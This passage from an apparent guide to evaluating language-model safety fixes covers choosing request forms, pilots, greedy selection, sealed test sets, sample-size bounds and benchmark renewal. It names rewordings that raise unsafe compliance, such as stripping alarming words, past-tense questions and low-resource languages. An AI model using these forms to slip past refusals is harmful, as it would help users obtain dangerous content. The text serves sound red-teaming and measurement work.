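The analysis makes the strong assumptions that meaning and surface contribute separately and linearly to the representation, at least for similar inputs, and that the surface is a fixed linear function of the meaning within each kind of trap. It also assumes that the new form leaves the meaning exactly unchanged, which is another strong assumption. Wang and colleagues didn't measure the angles or the sensitivities, so their experiments don't test the formula. A proper test would use the angles to predict which forms should fail, then check whether they do.

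The models' written reasoning also only partly fits the explanation. A judge found that the cunning questions barely changed how often models correctly identified what a disguised request was asking for, with differences of −1.9, +0.9 and +1.1 points. But the share of cases in which a safety rule governed the response before any harmful planning rose by 14 to 16 points. The training seems mainly to have made models act on their safety judgement more often.

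Wang and colleagues ran each configuration once. They also had no control group trained by the same method on ordinary questions, so some of the gain could come from the extra training itself. Their analysis is still a good reason to record what already varies in a fix's training data. If the data include many tones and lengths, testing another tone is probably less informative than testing a new language or answer format.

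### Three ways to choose

A tester can sample forms according to how often people use them, choose forms that remove a suspected cue, or search for the form that does most damage. In this invented example, a developer has estimated how often harmful requests arrive in each of four forms:

| Form | Share of harmful requests | Unsafe compliance rate |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 80% | 2% |
| Casual rewording | 15% | 3% |
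| Swahili | 4% | 10% |
| Rewording without alarming words | 1% | 60% |

Weighting each rate by its share of use gives an expected rate of 0.80 × 2% + 0.15 × 3% + 0.04 × 10% + 0.01 × 60% = 3.05%. A tester who suspects that the fix relies on alarming words would compare the 2% and 60% rates and conclude that it does. A tester searching for the worst case would also find the 60% rate, then look for a higher one.

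All three results can be correct, because they support different claims:

| Choice of forms | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| By expected use | An average rate for current users | The danger from users who change form after a refusal |
| By suspected cue | Whether the fix depends on that cue | How often this matters in use |
| By search | That failures exist, and a minimum for what a determined user can obtain | The typical rate, and what a longer search would find |

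A fair comparison uses the same seeds, judge and number of prompts for each policy, then assesses how well each policy's results support the claim it is meant to support. Comparing the number of failures found would unfairly favor search, since it is the only policy designed to maximize that number.

Usage shares come from past behaviour, and people will behave differently once they learn that a particular rewording works. Testing by cue depends on someone suspecting the right cue, but it can show which change mattered when an average can't, because it compares matched versions of the same request. D'Amour and colleagues call this a contrastive evaluation.

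Search produces forms suited to the model it was run on, so testing a second model with the worst forms for the first biases the comparison. Testers should search separately on each model with equal effort. Search also exaggerates the unsafe rate of the worst form it finds. Suppose 20 forms all have a true unsafe rate of 5%, and a tester tries each on 50 requests. If the results are independent, chance alone will make the worst form appear to have a rate of about 11% on average. The tester should measure the chosen form again on new seeds and report only that result.

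To decide whether to release a model, a developer usually needs an expected rate and a worst-case result. During development, tests by cue are the most useful because they suggest what to repair.

### From candidate forms to a final test

The following procedure combines the criteria:

1. List the cues on which the fix could rely. Look for phrases, sentence types, languages and formats that accompany refusals in its training data far more often than ordinary answers. Include distinctive features of any data that caused an earlier problem, since misbehaviour can return when a prompt resembles them.
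2. Build at least one candidate form for each cue, with harmless requests in the same form.
3. Check that each version keeps its intent and that the model understands it.
4. Run a small pilot on seeds reserved for this purpose.
5. Pick the form that exposes the most seeds not already known to fail. Repeat until the remaining forms add little or the budget runs out.
6. Seal some forms and a set of new seeds for the final test.

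*PatchBench* (2026), a benchmark for repairs that edit a model's activations, shows one way to do the second step. For each harmful request that got past a model's refusals, a language model writes 29 related prompts. Nineteen are harmful: ten paraphrases, two translations and seven versions with altered punctuation, capitals, spelling or grammar. The other ten are harmless; five copy the structure of the original and five reuse its alarming words. The researchers inspected about 50 of these sets before finalizing the instructions for generating them. Paraphrases make up more than half of the harmful versions, so anyone mainly interested in language or format should change the proportions.

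The next table shows an invented pilot with 20 seeds, numbered 1 to 20.

| Form | Versions that keep the intent | Versions understood | Seeds answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canonical | 20 | 20 | 1 |
| Machine paraphrase | 20 | 20 | 1, 2 |
| No alarming words | 19 | 20 | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 |
| Question instead of command | 20 | 20 | 3, 4, 5, 6, 9 |
| Swahili | 19 | 18 | 1, 10, 11, 12 |
| Answer as a table | 20 | 20 | 7, 13 |
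| Question about the past | 11 | 20 | 14, 15, 16, 17, 18 |
| Yoruba | 19 | 5 | none |

The tester sets aside two forms, the questions about the past and the Yoruba requests. Nine of the 20 questions about the past no longer ask for the same thing as the original requests, so the tester has to rewrite them before counting the model's failures on them. The model understood only five of the Yoruba requests, so the lack of unsafe answers is almost no evidence of whether it refuses unsafe requests in Yoruba.

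Of the other forms, removing alarming words comes first because it exposes six new seeds. Questions have the next-highest failure rate, but four of their five failures are already in the set, so they would add only seed 9. Swahili comes second because it adds three seeds. The canonical form and these two cover ten of the 13 seeds that failed in the usable forms. Adding the two forms with the highest failure rates instead would have covered eight. Paraphrases, questions and tables would each add one more seed, and the tester can choose between them by how often people use them.

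This method, called greedy selection, doesn't always find the best combination. It is guaranteed to expose at least 63% as many new seeds in the pilot as the best combination of the same number of forms, but the guarantee doesn't cover seeds outside the pilot. It also favours forms on which the judge wrongly labels safe answers as unsafe, because those errors look like new failures, so a person should read the answers that decided each choice.

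Selecting prompts for how well they divide models can be only modestly better than choosing at random. *SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) used greedy selection to choose individual prompts, giving the most weight to those that divided models. If a share p of models handles a prompt safely, the prompt's weight depends on p(1 − p), which is highest when half the models succeed and zero when all succeed or all fail. The selected safety prompts separated 94% of pairs of models by more than one percentage point, compared with 85% for random selections of the same size. In a small pilot, choosing at random from each family of forms may therefore work nearly as well as greedy selection.

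Sealing means that nobody who works on the fix can see the final prompts or their results. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) describes a strict version used with general-knowledge questions. The system that generated and filtered rewordings had no access to the tested model's answers to them. Before revealing those answers, the researchers recorded a hash of the prompts, a code that changes if anyone edits the file. Their method was better than chance at finding individual rewordings that caused errors, but it found no new type of rewording that consistently did. Some failures may therefore be specific to particular sentences, and testers who consider only named types of rewording could miss them.

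The sealed set should contain new forms as well as new seeds. If developers have seen the Swahili results and fixed the failures, new Swahili requests no longer test a held-out shift. Testers can divide each family in advance, for example by using Swahili in the pilot and keeping Hausa for the sealed set. If they use the sealed set to choose between two fixes, it becomes tuning data.

### How many requests

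Suppose a model gives no unsafe answers to n independent requests in one form. If its true unsafe rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. It gives the number of requests needed to support a claim when none of them fails:

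| Claim about the unsafe rate | Requests needed with no failures |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | 59 |
| Below 1% | 299 |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 |

The bound is about 4.7/n with one failure and about 6.3/n with two. The repeated runs by Zhou and colleagues exposed none of 370 seeds, so the rule gives a bound of 0.8%, slightly below their two-sided limit of 1.0%.

Versions of one seed don't count as separate trials. If 300 prompts are rewordings of ten seeds, and all versions of a seed succeed or fail together, then observing no failures gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate of 26% instead of 1%. In the translated tests by Neuwinger and colleagues, Gemma-4-31B gave unsafe answers to 27.8% of "privacy and property" prompts and 6.1% of "harm and misuse" prompts. All the privacy prompts came from a single seed, compared with 103 seeds in the other category, so the gap doesn't establish a particular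 weakness on privacy.

Imperfect judges raise the bound too. If a judge catches only 71% of unsafe answers in some form, the bound from 300 answers labelled safe is 3 / (0.71 × 300) = 1.4%. Testing more forms also makes it more likely that at least one bound is wrong. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1% in every one of ten forms, a tester needs about 530 requests per form with no failures.

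A comparison between two forms depends on how many seeds change result. Zhou and colleagues' comparisons typically had 26 changed seeds, which is enough to detect a difference only when far more seeds change in one direction than the other. Getting that many takes about 260 seeds if 10% change and about 520 if 5% change. Testers can use a pilot of 20 seeds to choose which forms to test, but not to establish that one form is worse than another.

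Given these numbers, testing many forms properly takes a lot of resources. It is usually better to test three or four well-chosen forms on 300 seeds than 20 forms on 50, unless the goal is to find any failure at all.

### When a form stops being new

Once a form is published, developers may soon add it to their training data to fix the known weakness. A later model may therefore succeed on past-tense questions only because its developers knew about them. This is still an improvement for users who ask such questions, but it is weaker evidence of how the model will handle an unfamiliar form.

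Old tests can also turn out to contain shortcuts. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* gives the example of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of common-sense reasoning designed to be hard to solve with superficial cues. Language models eventually did suspiciously well, and researchers who examined the test found more shortcuts than its designers had expected.

SSP-Bench is designed to avoid both problems by generating new prompts for each evaluation. For safety tests, a language model writes harmful requests based on documented incidents involving AI and automated systems, and checks remove any that are off topic or have lost their harmful intent. Deniz and colleagues compared the results with an existing leaderboard that averages nine fixed safety tests. The table gives safety rates, with ranks among 14 models in brackets.

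| Model | Fixed tests | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.3% (1st) | 99.3% (2nd) |
| Phi-4 | 99.0% (2nd) | 86.7% (7th) |
| GPT-4o | 97.3% (6th) | 68.0% (12th) |
| GPT-5 mini | 95.6% (9th) | 96.9% (4th) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.8% (10th) | 51.7% (14th) |
| Gemini 3 Flash (preview) | 93.1% (12th) | 55.5% (13th) |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 85.6% (14th) | 99.1% (3rd) |

The two rankings were almost unrelated, with a Kendall's tau of −0.016 (1 means the same order, 0 means no relationship and −1 means the reverse order). Most of the disagreement arose because the fixed tests measure different things, not because models had learned the old prompts. Seven of the nine fixed tests measure refusals, while the other two measure whether a model's output contains harmful language. When Deniz and colleagues used only the seven refusal tests, tau rose to 0.670, meaning that about five in six pairs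 of models kept the same order.

New wording probably explains little of the remaining disagreement, since tau was nearly the same for prompts based directly on the source material (0.732) and prompts whose wording the system had altered (0.735). The new prompts also differ from the old ones in topic and difficulty, and the selection favoured prompts on which models performed differently, which helps explain why scores were so much further apart. The comparison is good evidence that a leaderboard's ranking can depend on its choice of tests, but it doesn't show how much of any model's high score came from having seen the old prompts.

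Renewing the test set regularly makes results harder to compare over time, since a new set may be easier or harder than the last. Rankings seem to stay mostly stable. When Deniz and colleagues ran the whole process three times, about 97% of pairs of models kept the same safety order between runs. Comparing scores needs more care. Before retiring the old set, testers can run both sets on the same model version and use the difference in scores to separate a change in the test from a change in the next model.
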